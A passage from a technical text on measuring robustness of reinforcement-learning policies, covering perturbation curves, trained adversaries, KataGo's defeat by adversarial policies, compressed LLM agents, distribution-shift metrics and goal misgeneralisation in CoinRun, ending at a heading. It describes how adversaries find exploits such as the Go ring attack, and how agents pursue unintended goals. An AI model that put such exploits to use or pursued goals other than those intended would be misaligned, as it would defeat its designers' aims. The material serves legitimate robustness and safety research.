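Plotting the average return against the size of the disturbance gives a *perturbation curve*. If $J(\epsilon)$ is the average return at size $\epsilon$, three common summaries of the curve are

$$D(\epsilon) = \frac{J(0) - J(\epsilon)}{J(0)}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon^* = \min\{\epsilon : J(\epsilon) < \tau\}$$

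$D$ is the percentage drop in return at one perturbation size. $A$ is the average return over all sizes up to the largest tested, computed as the area under the curve divided by that largest size. $\epsilon^*$ is the size at which the policy fails the task, meaning that its return falls below a chosen level $\tau$.

Two policies can have the same area and fail at different sizes. Here are the average returns of two pole-balancing policies with increasing sensor error:

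| Sensor error | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 500 | 500 |
| 1 degree | 480 | 380 |
| 2 degrees | 460 | 320 |
| 3 degrees | 100 | 260 |
| 4 degrees | 60 | 220 |

If straight lines connect the points, the area is 330 for both. With a threshold of 250, B looks more robust, because A falls below the threshold at a sensor error of about 2.6 degrees and B at about 3.3. With a threshold of 400, A looks more robust, because it falls below at about 2.2 degrees and B at about 0.8. A is the better choice if the sensor is rarely wrong by more than two degrees, and B is better if errors of three degrees are common.

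The area under the curve also depends on the largest perturbation tested. If the test had stopped at two degrees, A would have averaged 480 and B 395, and the results would not have shown A's collapse. A tester who knows how often each perturbation size occurs in practice can weight the curve by those frequencies instead of counting every size equally.

Like other ratios, the percentage drop makes little sense when returns are negative or close to zero. The average at each perturbation size can also hide a few disastrous episodes, so it helps to plot the CVaR or the share of failures as well. Xie and colleagues, for instance, count the patients whose outcomes are more than three months worse than they would be on continuous treatment.

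### A matched comparison on a pendulum

A comparison of two training methods needs matching too. For example, *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2026) compares Double DQN, an ordinary learning algorithm, with two versions of a robust method, which trains for the worst case within a set of allowed changes to the dynamics. The task is to swing up a pendulum with a motor that reverses each push with a probability of 0.10 during training.

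For this motor fault, a reversal probability $p$ belongs to the allowed set if

$$\frac{(p - p_0)^2}{p_0(1-p_0)} \le \delta$$

where $p_0$ is the training probability of 0.10 and $\delta$, the size of the set, is 0.25. The largest allowed value is $p = 0.25$, since $0.15^2/0.09 = 0.25$. Mandal and colleagues label tests beyond that value as stress tests outside the set, so readers can tell which results the method had prepared for.

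They matched the methods in several ways:

1. For each seed, all three methods started from the same partly trained network and the same stored data.
2. Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five development seeds, then froze them and reported results from ten other seeds.
3. Each final policy played 100 episodes, with the same starting states and the same random draws for motor faults across methods.
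4. They averaged the episodes for each seed, took the difference between the methods within that seed, and calculated the confidence interval from the ten differences.

The methods differed little at reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05. At 0.25, one version of the robust method scored 129 points higher than the ordinary algorithm (95% confidence interval 95 to 164), and the other scored 125 points higher (86 to 165).

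Using ten differences instead of 1,000 episodes is right because the question is whether the training method helps, and each method produced only ten policies. The interval implies that the gain had a standard deviation of about 48 points across seeds, so a gain of 129 is unlikely to be luck. To interpret that gain, a reader also needs the returns of both methods, because the standard reward allows returns from about −3,250 to 0 in a 200-step episode. Mandal and colleagues describe the experiment as an implementation study and did not compare their method with other specialised robust algorithms.

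### Random noise and worst-case search

The reversals on the pendulum were random. A test with random noise estimates the average return over many disturbances, whereas a worst-case test searches for the disturbance that does the most damage. The *worst-case return* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an *adversary*, a rule that chooses the disturbance at every step. The set $\Sigma$ contains the allowed adversaries, and $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against $\sigma$.

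Random noise and adversarial perturbations of the same size can give very different test results. Suppose a policy drops the pole only if the angle reading is wrong by two degrees in the same direction for twenty steps in a row. If the error's direction is random at each step, this happens in about one 500-step episode in 2,200. An adversary with the same two-degree limit can cause it in every episode. Random noise would therefore be a fair test for an ordinary faulty sensor, but a poor one for a sensor that sticks or an attacker who controls the reading.

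The pendulum test has a similar gap because it covers only one member of its allowed set, a reversal probability of 0.25 in every state. The set also permits probabilities that differ between states, and the worst case would concentrate reversals where they do the most harm. The true worst-case return may therefore be lower than the return measured.

#### Why a trained adversary gives only an upper estimate

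Researchers can rarely try every allowed adversary. They usually train one, $\hat{\sigma}$, by reinforcement learning, and reward it for lowering the policy's return. Because $\hat{\sigma}$ is only one member of the set,

$$J(\pi, \hat{\sigma}) \ge \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\pi, \sigma)$$

Apart from sampling error, the return measured under a trained adversary cannot be lower than the policy's worst-case return, so a weak adversary makes a policy look more robust than it is. Suppose policy A has a worst-case return of 200 and policy B has one of 300. If A's adversary learns badly and lowers A's return only to 450, while B's adversary lowers B's return to 320, the test wrongly ranks A as more robust.

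Xie and colleagues state this limit for their own results. After training the treatment policies, they froze each one and trained a new adversary against it for 2,000 updates. Every month, the adversary could choose among 32 settings for how fast the cancer cells grow and how strongly they compete. Its choice took effect in only a share of the months, and the simulator picked a setting at random in the rest. The return is the number of months before the disease progresses, up to 65:

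| Share of months under the adversary's control | Ordinary training | Robust training | Existing clinical rule | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.7 | 53.1 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 50.9 | 19.1 | 16.0 |
| 25% | 39.1 | 46.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 31.0 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 100% | 17.5 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The robust policies were trained with an adversary controlling half the months. The clinical rule pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its starting level and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting level.

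In the table, the clinical rule did slightly better with 10% adversarial control than with none, which illustrates why the measured return is only an upper estimate of the worst case. A true worst-case return could not rise as the adversary gained control, because the adversary could always choose at random and do at least as much damage as before. The difference is only 0.09 months and may be sampling noise, but either way the adversary had not found a choice that hurt the rule.

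Three ordinary policies that differed only in seed averaged 50.3, 50.3 and 50.4 months in the undisturbed model, but 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months under full adversarial control. Either the third policy was much more robust than the others, or its adversary was weaker. Xie and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by testing every adversary against every policy and keeping each policy's lowest return. The advantage of robust training looks more secure, since all three of its runs ended between 24.7 and 25.8 months, above the best ordinary run.

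Training several adversaries gives a tighter estimate of a policy's worst-case return than training one. But the policy's average return against each adversary is noisy, so the lowest of these averages tends to be too low, just as the highest checkpoint score tends to be too high. The tester should therefore pick the strongest adversary on one set of episodes and report its effect on a separate set.

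For very small tasks, researchers can test robustness without training an adversary. On a grid world with a cliff, Mandal and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from future values, to compute almost exactly the best worst-case values any policy could achieve. They also calculated, without running episodes, how fixed policies perform at each slip probability. The ordinary policy did better near the training conditions, and the robust one did better as slips became more frequent. These calculations are impractical when a task has too many states to list.

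### Robust-Gymnasium

Results from different papers are hard to compare if each paper uses its own disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared toolkit with more than sixty tasks, including simulated walkers, robot arms and hands, and teams of agents. In each task, a tester can disturb the observations (which can include the reward), the actions or the environment. The disturbance can come at every step, at intervals or only in some episodes.

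The toolkit has four kinds of disturbance. Random noise and adversarial attacks can affect any of the targets. The other two change the environment. One alters the robot itself, such as the length of its torso, and the other alters its surroundings, such as the wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way. Not every task supports every disturbance.

Gu and colleagues tested ten algorithms:

| Disturbance | Task | Result |
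|---|---|---|
| Random noise in observations or actions | Simulated runner | PPO and SAC got worse quickly as the noise grew |
| Changing gravity and wind, or a changing body shape | Four-legged and one-legged robots | OMPO did much worse than under fixed conditions |
| Linked changes in the position, height or colour of objects | Robot arm opening a door or lifting an object | RSC held up better than ATLA and DBC |
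| Random noise in actions or in the safety-cost signal | Two-legged walker | CRPO got worse quickly, while PCRPO held up better |
| Random noise in observations, actions or rewards | Runner controlled by two agents | MAPPO and IPPO both got worse |

OMPO's failure is the most informative because it was built for changing dynamics. The label "robust" is therefore not enough to predict how well a method will handle a particular disturbance.

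Most of these experiments disturbed the agent during both training and testing, so they don't isolate the robustness of the finished policy, and neither do the learning curves in the traffic-signal study. PCRPO did better with disturbances than without, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that some disturbance during training can help. Only a test that leaves training undisturbed measures how a finished policy handles a new disturbance. Gu and colleagues also ran such tests for PPO and SAC, and performance fell more in those.

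A language model also served as an adversary. It received a description of the task and the current state and reward, then produced a false observation within set limits. PPO lost more performance on a four-legged robot under this attack than under uniform random noise from the same range. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps. This confirms that random noise can understate the danger, but an adversary trained against the policy might well do more damage than the language model, which had no such training.

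### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

In a board game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a worst-case test means searching for the opponent that the program handles worst. The best-known example involves KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary against it, which could consult the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

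The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Yet the adversary was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

An early version of the adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program. The adversary also won a few per cent of its games against other strong Go programs it had never trained against.

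KataGo's average win rate did not reveal its weakness to a trained adversary. It won almost every game against ordinary opponents, including the best humans, but its worst-case win rate was below 3%. A low return against a trained adversary proves that an agent has a weakness, but a high return may only mean that the adversary was poor, because the measured return is an upper estimate of the worst-case return.

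*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested three defences:

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring position | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing its network with a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defended programs could beat the original adversary, so a tester who had used only that adversary would have concluded that those defences worked. Most of the new adversaries still won with variations of the ring attack, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of the attack but were still vulnerable to others. Apparently no later published test has shown a defended program holding out against newly trained adversaries, so the problem still appears unsolved.

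The Go results are stronger evidence than most perturbation tests because the adversaries made only legal moves, so nobody had to decide how large a disturbance was realistic. But the adversaries had practiced extensively against a fixed program, so their win rates do not estimate how often KataGo would lose to someone who wasn't trying to exploit it.

### Compressed and perturbed language-model agents

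Companies often compress a language model after training to make it cheaper to run, so the policy in use is not exactly the one they trained. *Pruning* removes parts of the network, and *quantisation* stores its parameters with fewer bits.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters on two benchmarks. WebShop has the agent buy products on a simulated website, and ALFWorld has it do household tasks in a text-based world. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which adds noise to the network during training but adds less to its sensitive parts. These are average success rates over three seeds, in per cent:

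| Change to the trained policy | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, noise in training | ALFWorld, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 |
| Random noise in internal signals | 18.7 | 30.1 | 65.0 |
| Random removal of 5% of internal channels | 12.2 | 20.9 | 54.6 |
| Pruning of 20% of internal channels | 2.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 45.2 | 55.7 | 87.0 |

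After the same share of channels was pruned, agents trained the ordinary way kept 4% of their original success rate on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. After quantisation, they lost about a fifth of their successes on WebShop and almost none on ALFWorld. A compression method that is harmless on one task may therefore be harmful on another.

The evidence for the new method is stronger under noise and pruning than under quantisation. With 6-bit quantisation, the new method's success rate was 10.5 points higher than that of ordinary training, but this difference could be partly due to chance because the ordinary training results had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across only three seeds. Under random noise, the difference was 11.4 points, and the standard deviations for the two methods were 3.0 and 1.8 points. The experiments used a single small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

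The results show how a percentage drop can mislead. A simpler method, which added equal noise to every channel in training, kept 35% of its WebShop success rate under random noise, compared with 33% for ordinary training. It looked more robust only because its success rate without noise was lower, at 50.6%. Under noise, it succeeded 17.9% of the time, compared with 18.7% for ordinary training.

#### A definition that accepts a total collapse

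Wang and colleagues also give a formal definition of robustness. Let $J(\pi^{\xi})$ be the return of a policy after perturbation $\xi$, and let $\bar{J}$ be its average return over perturbations up to a given size. The policy is *probabilistically robust* if

$$\Pr\left[J(\pi^{\xi}) \ge \bar{J} - \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \beta$$

so that its return falls more than $\epsilon$ below the average with a probability of at most $\beta$. With $\epsilon = 5$ percentage points and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, at least 90% of perturbations must leave the success rate no more than 5 points below the average. A stricter version, *uniform robustness*, requires this of every allowed perturbation.

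Because $\bar{J}$ is the average return *after* perturbation, a policy can meet even the strict version of the definition while performing far worse than it does undisturbed. A policy that succeeds 57% of the time undisturbed and 2% of the time after every perturbation still qualifies, since its return never falls below its own perturbed average. The definition thus measures how consistent a policy is under perturbation, but not how much performance it loses. The success rates in the table show that loss, so the two measures should be read together.

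### Disturbances outside the test

A perturbation curve applies only to the kind of disturbance the tester chose. In the cancer simulator, the policy trained with random errors in PSA did best under such errors, at 44.5 months, compared with 38.7 for a policy trained against changes in the disease. When an adversary controlled the disease parameters in a quarter of the months, the order reversed, with 40.9 months for the first policy and 46.6 for the second. A tester who measured only one kind of disturbance would have recommended a policy that did clearly worse under the other.

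Testing disturbances one at a time can also miss failures that occur only when they are combined. A pole-balancing policy might cope with a two-degree sensor error and with a weak motor but drop the pole when both occur. Testing five kinds of disturbance separately, each at four sizes, plus one undisturbed condition, requires 21 conditions, or 2,100 episodes at 100 episodes each. Testing every combination requires $5^5 = 3{,}125$ conditions and 312,500 episodes. Testing all pairs is a reasonable compromise, since it adds only 160 conditions to the original 21. Robust-Gymnasium lets testers combine disturbances, while Xie and colleagues tested errors in PSA and changes in the disease separately.

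The spacing of the perturbation sizes also matters. Testing only errors of one, two and three degrees can miss unusual behavior at a hundredth of a degree, because some policies respond chaotically to tiny disturbances. Brief disturbances also reveal little about how a policy copes with a lasting change in its environment, which requires a different test.

Finally, a curve can be flat because the policy is bad or because it ignores what the tester disturbed. The treatment policies responded to errors in PSA as follows:

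| Policy | Months with exact PSA | Months with PSA errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.4 | 33.0 | 35% |
| Training with PSA errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 3% |
| Existing clinical rule | 29.6 | 16.5 | 44% |
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | 0% |

Continuous treatment had the smallest drop in return because it never uses the PSA reading, but it was the worst policy in both conditions. The ordinary policy lost a third of its return and still gave patients twice as many months as continuous treatment.

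An agent that already scores near the minimum can lose only a few points under perturbation, so a small drop is weak evidence that it is robust. When Wang and colleagues quantised their WebShop agents to 4 bits, success rates dropped to single digits for every training method, and they note that differences between policies are less informative at that level. If one agent falls from 57% to 4% and another from 6% to 4%, the first has lost 53 points and the second only 2, but both now fail almost every time. Plotting both agents' raw scores, with a random policy's score as a reference line, shows how close each was to the minimum before and after the perturbation.

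## Testing a trained policy in a changed environment

A gust of wind disturbs the cart only briefly. Fitting a heavier pole causes a *distribution shift*, a lasting difference between the conditions the policy was trained in and those it now faces. Testing under a lasting change also means asking whether the agent recovers and how well any agent could do in the new conditions.

### Five sources of shift

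Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace every shift to the parts of a single step. They write the probability of everything that happens in a step as a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $o$ what the agent observes, $a$ its action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. At the start of an episode, $p(s)$ is the distribution of starting states. Each factor can change, and pole balancing has an example of each:

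- *Initial states*: episodes start with the pole leaning 8 degrees instead of nearly upright.
- *Observation*: the angle sensor now sits two degrees off.
- *Policy implementation*: the owner compresses the network, which changes some of its pushes.
- *Transition dynamics*: the pole is heavier.
- *Reward*: the task now also pays for staying near the centre.

An agent can encounter new data even when its environment has not shifted. If obstacles have always moved one cell per step, the agent sees a different scene each time, but the environment shifts only when they start to move two cells. An agent may also see unfamiliar places because it has learned to reach them.

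A shift can also leave the observations looking the same. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows "left" in 70% of episodes before and after the shift, so someone monitoring only the images would not notice the change until the agent moves.

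### Frozen policies and agents that go on learning

A frozen policy can only carry over what it already does. An agent that goes on learning may do badly at first and then recover, so its result depends on when the researcher measures it. Wibowo and colleagues treat these as separate tests and propose a set of metrics for them. They first convert performance to a scale from 0 to 1, written $Z_t$, using fixed bounds for the task. If $t_0$ is the last measurement before the shift and $H$ the number of episodes observed after it, then

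$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = Z_{t_0+1} - Z_{t_0}, \qquad Z_{\text{end}} = Z_{t_0+H}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rec}} = Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min}$$

$\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ is the *immediate impact*, measured before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the *endpoint performance*. $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the *recovery gain*, the rise from the lowest performance after the shift, $Z_{\min}$, to $Z_{\text{end}}$.

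The *recovery time* $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time from the shift until performance first reaches a chosen target after its lowest point. It is 0 if the agent needed no recovery and $H$ if it never reached the target.

The *shift adaptation score* (SAS) combines these values, except for the immediate impact:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}, \qquad Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}})$$

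where $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are the average performance before and after the shift. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 0.90 before the shift and 0.60 after it, with a low of 0.30 and an endpoint of 0.80, and never gets back to a target of 0.90. Its recovery gain is 0.50, its recovery time is the whole window, $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.69 and the SAS is 0.67.

A second agent with exactly the same results after the shift, but an average of only 0.60 before it, would have an SAS of 0.63. That is lower than the SAS of the agent that lost 0.30, even though the second agent lost nothing on average. Wibowo and colleagues deliberately adjust the score towards earlier performance to give some credit for it, but this makes the SAS a poor measure of how little an agent lost. The separate metrics are easier to interpret.

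#### Three algorithms in a grid world

Wibowo and colleagues tried the metrics on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO for 250 episodes, changed one source, and let the agents learn for another 150. (DQN learns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from what they have just collected.) The agents' starting positions moved from the bottom edge to the right edge, the view slipped by one cell in each direction, rounding made the networks' outputs coarser, the obstacles began to move, or the rewards changed. These are the mean SAS values over five runs:

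| Source of the shift | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Moving obstacles affected DQN least and PPO most. DQN's success rate fell from 0.96 before the shift to a low of 0.66, and ended at 0.91. PPO's fell from 0.73 to 0.29 and ended at 0.40.

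The immediate impacts are much less informative because each success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, which one new episode can change by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate impact was therefore only −0.016 when the view slipped, although its success rate later fell as low as 0.17. A researcher could measure the true impact by freezing the agent at the moment of the shift and running a few hundred episodes under the new conditions.

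The recovery times are also hard to interpret. The target was a success rate of 0.90, but A2C and PPO had averaged only 0.81 and 0.73 before the shift, so a run could regain its old level and still count as unrecovered. PPO's mean recovery time after the reward change was 90 episodes, which could come from three runs that never recovered (counted as 150 each) and two that needed no recovery (0 each).

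If an agent is still learning when the environment shifts, its performance also needs to be compared with runs that had no shift. PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after the rounding, but runs without the shift did even better, so the rise doesn't show that the shift was harmless.

### Does success under one source carry over to another?

Wibowo and colleagues claim that success under one source of shift does not establish robustness under another. Their grid-world results support this, since DQN's score ranges from 0.84 for moving obstacles to 0.45 for new starting positions. The evidence for the finer rankings is weak because there were only five runs and, as the researchers acknowledge, several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. They also tested each source of shift at only one size, so the results can't establish which source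 is hardest in general.

Better evidence comes from frozen policies in RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of visual changes, whose results Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse. These are success rates in per cent for four methods that control a simulated robot hand from images, under the harder version of each change:

| Method | Training conditions (approximate) | New colours | Moving background and light | New camera position |
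|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |

PIE-G did best of the four methods with new colours but kept less than a fifth of its success rate when the camera moved. SGQN coped much better than PIE-G with the moved camera, though it did much worse with new colours. Someone who had tested only colours would have chosen the wrong method for a robot whose camera might get knocked.

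Success under one source of change does not prove success under another, but it can be a good guide when both changes look alike to the agent. The four methods rank in the same order under new colours and under moving backgrounds, with nearly the same success rates, even though the taxonomy assigns the first change to initial states and the second to transition dynamics.

Robustness to one change may not carry over to another, even when both come from the same source. In a driving simulator, SVEA had a return of 98 under mild changes in weather and lighting, slightly above its return in training, but 3.3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues count both as changes in initial states, because the simulator fixes weather, lighting and road layout at the start of an episode. A robustness claim should therefore name the source of change, the particular changes tested and their size.

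### Comparing the return with what is attainable

A policy's return can fall in a new environment because the policy copes badly or because less reward is available there. Suppose a delivery robot earns 900 points a day and then moves to a warehouse with far fewer parcels, where even the best possible policy would earn only 500.

| | Return before | Return after | Best attainable return after | Raw drop | Share of attainable return |
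|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 900 | 450 | 500 | 50% | 90% |
| Second robot | 900 | 700 | 950 | 22% | 74% |

Retraining could gain the first robot at most 50 points, whereas the second robot falls 250 points short of what retraining could achieve. The first robot looks more fragile only because its raw drop is larger. The raw drop isn't a measure of the policy, though it still matters to an owner who has to live on the income.

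If a policy can earn some return without any skill, the share should be measured from that return instead of from zero. The share is then a normalised score whose two baselines are the return from random actions and the best attainable return in the new environment. If random driving earned 440 in the first warehouse, the robot's share would be 10/60, or 17%.

The SAS does not make this correction, because its bounds stay the same after the shift. Wibowo and colleagues use the success rate in their grid world, which avoids only part of the difficulty. Their new rewards subtract 0.1 per move and give 1 for reaching the target, compared with 0.0001 and 10 before. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent now does better by staying put than by reaching a target more than ten moves away, so a fall in the success rate could reflect a correct response to the new rewards.

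#### The cost of a reference agent

Researchers usually don't know the best attainable return in the changed environment, so they have to estimate it by training a new agent there. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that training PPO on one simple video game for 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. A study with five sources of shift at four sizes each would have 20 changed environments. At that rate, training five reference agents in each would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days, on one processor, while testing the frozen policy for a hundred episodes in each takes minutes.

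Apart from sampling error, a trained reference agent's return also cannot exceed the best possible return, and may fall short of it. If the reference agent reaches 470 in the first warehouse instead of 500, the robot's return is 96% of the reference instead of 90%. A poorly trained reference agent therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is.

In a very small environment, researchers can compute the best return exactly without training a reference agent, and in a game with a fixed prize the maximum return is obvious. Training a reference agent on a real power plant or a real patient may not be an option, and a detailed simulator is then the best substitute.

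### Decline hidden in an average

An environment may keep changing after a policy is deployed, as when a robot's joints wear. Fujimoto and colleagues give a hypothetical example of three agents, all with an average return of 10. The first agent's return stays level, the second's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest, for example by falling evenly from 15 to 5. An average over the whole test ranks the three equally, although the third would be a poor choice to keep using.

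They therefore propose treating the returns of successive episodes as a *time series*, a sequence whose order matters. How to use this series depends on whether the researcher controls the shift.

#### A shift that the researcher controls

If the researcher controls the shift, two copies of the agent play the same episodes with the same seeds, and only one copy meets the shift, halfway through. The effect is the *difference in differences*:

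$$\mathrm{DiD} = \left(\bar{X}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{X}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar{X}^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{X}^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{X}$ is an average return. In a deterministic environment both copies behave identically before the shift, so those terms cancel. If the shifted copy then averages 12 and the control 19, the effect is −7 per episode, or −350 over 50 episodes.

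Fujimoto and colleagues rank agents by this running total, which has the same weakness as the raw drop. An agent that falls from 20 to 12 ranks below one that falls from 10 to 9, even though the first agent still scores higher.

Their Atari results show how much the choice of measure matters. They altered the game images to mislead trained A2C and PPO agents. With constant attacks from the halfway point, PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C, so they judged A2C more robust. With attacks at random moments, PPO had the higher forecast returns, though the difference was clear only in Pong. The disagreement probably comes partly from the different timing of the attacks and partly from comparing losses in one test and levels in the other.

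They also tested five agents that jointly manage a power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group made little difference, but replacing three caused a steep fall in performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent lowered performance more than replacing three with trained ones.

#### A shift that nobody controls

If the shift comes at unknown times, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting each agent's returns over the next 100 episodes. They use Holt's damped trend method:

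$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the current level of the returns, $b_t$ their recent change per episode, and $\phi$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes the trend fade. The forecast has a 99% *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the future value with 99% probability. One agent is clearly better than another if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap.

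With a level of 80, a change of −2 per episode and $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast for ten episodes ahead is about 68, and forecasts further ahead never fall below 62. If the returns kept falling by 2 per episode, they would reach zero after 40 episodes. Damping helps avoid exaggerating trends, but here the forecast would miss the collapse.

Forecasts help little with an unforeseen shift. Fujimoto and colleagues fitted theirs to episodes in which the random attacks were already happening, so the forecasts extend a shift that is present in the data. Fifty normal episodes contain no information about a camera that will break in the sixtieth, and the prediction interval is calculated as if the camera will keep working. The published plots end in forecasts instead of measured returns, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were. The method makes most sense for gradual wear, where a clear downward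 trend can alert the owner to inspect the machine. For sudden changes, a controlled test of the likely ones is more useful.

### Unseen levels of a game

The best-known tests of changed environments use video games that generate their own levels. Researchers train an agent on a limited set of levels, then test the frozen policy on new ones. They report the *generalisation gap*, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the new levels.

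Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on. A character starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the right end. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, five times for each size, and measured each final agent's performance over 10,000 episodes. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000.

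The 2019 study extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. With 500, the gap was small in some games only because the agents did badly on the training levels too. In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but when the levels came in random order, their play showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A rising learning curve on a fixed sequence may therefore reflect memorisation.

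Researchers still use the test. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) states that algorithms such as PPO have significant gaps in all 16 games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard protocol for the easier version, which trains agents on 200 levels per game and tests them on an unlimited supply of new ones. Recent figures for the gap are hard to find. The numbers above describe agents from 2018 and 2019 and may not hold for newer algorithms.

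New levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the test doesn't measure how a policy responds to changes in features the generator keeps fixed. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right end of the level.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, ten times as many as agents had needed to close the generalization gap in the Procgen games. The agents learned to get past the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random accessible place in each level. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

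Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, as the designer intended, so the failure did not come from a misspecified reward.

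#### Why the training return could not reveal it

Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward of the same size for reaching the right end. On the training levels the two places coincide, so

$$J_R(\pi) = J_{R'}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $J$ is the expected return. An agent that wants the coin and one that only runs right can have identical returns in every training episode. More episodes, more seeds or a different summary, such as the CVaR or the drawdown, would not separate them. Unseen levels from the same generator wouldn't either, so an agent could have no generalisation gap and still have the wrong goal.

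The return in the new environment is also ambiguous. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The difference is too large to be sampling error, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Without the crude policy for comparison, the 59.13% would have been easy to misread as a sign that the agent was at least partly looking for the coin.

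Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often their agents would have missed an invisible coin. The agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it may have influenced them slightly.

#### Right end or wall

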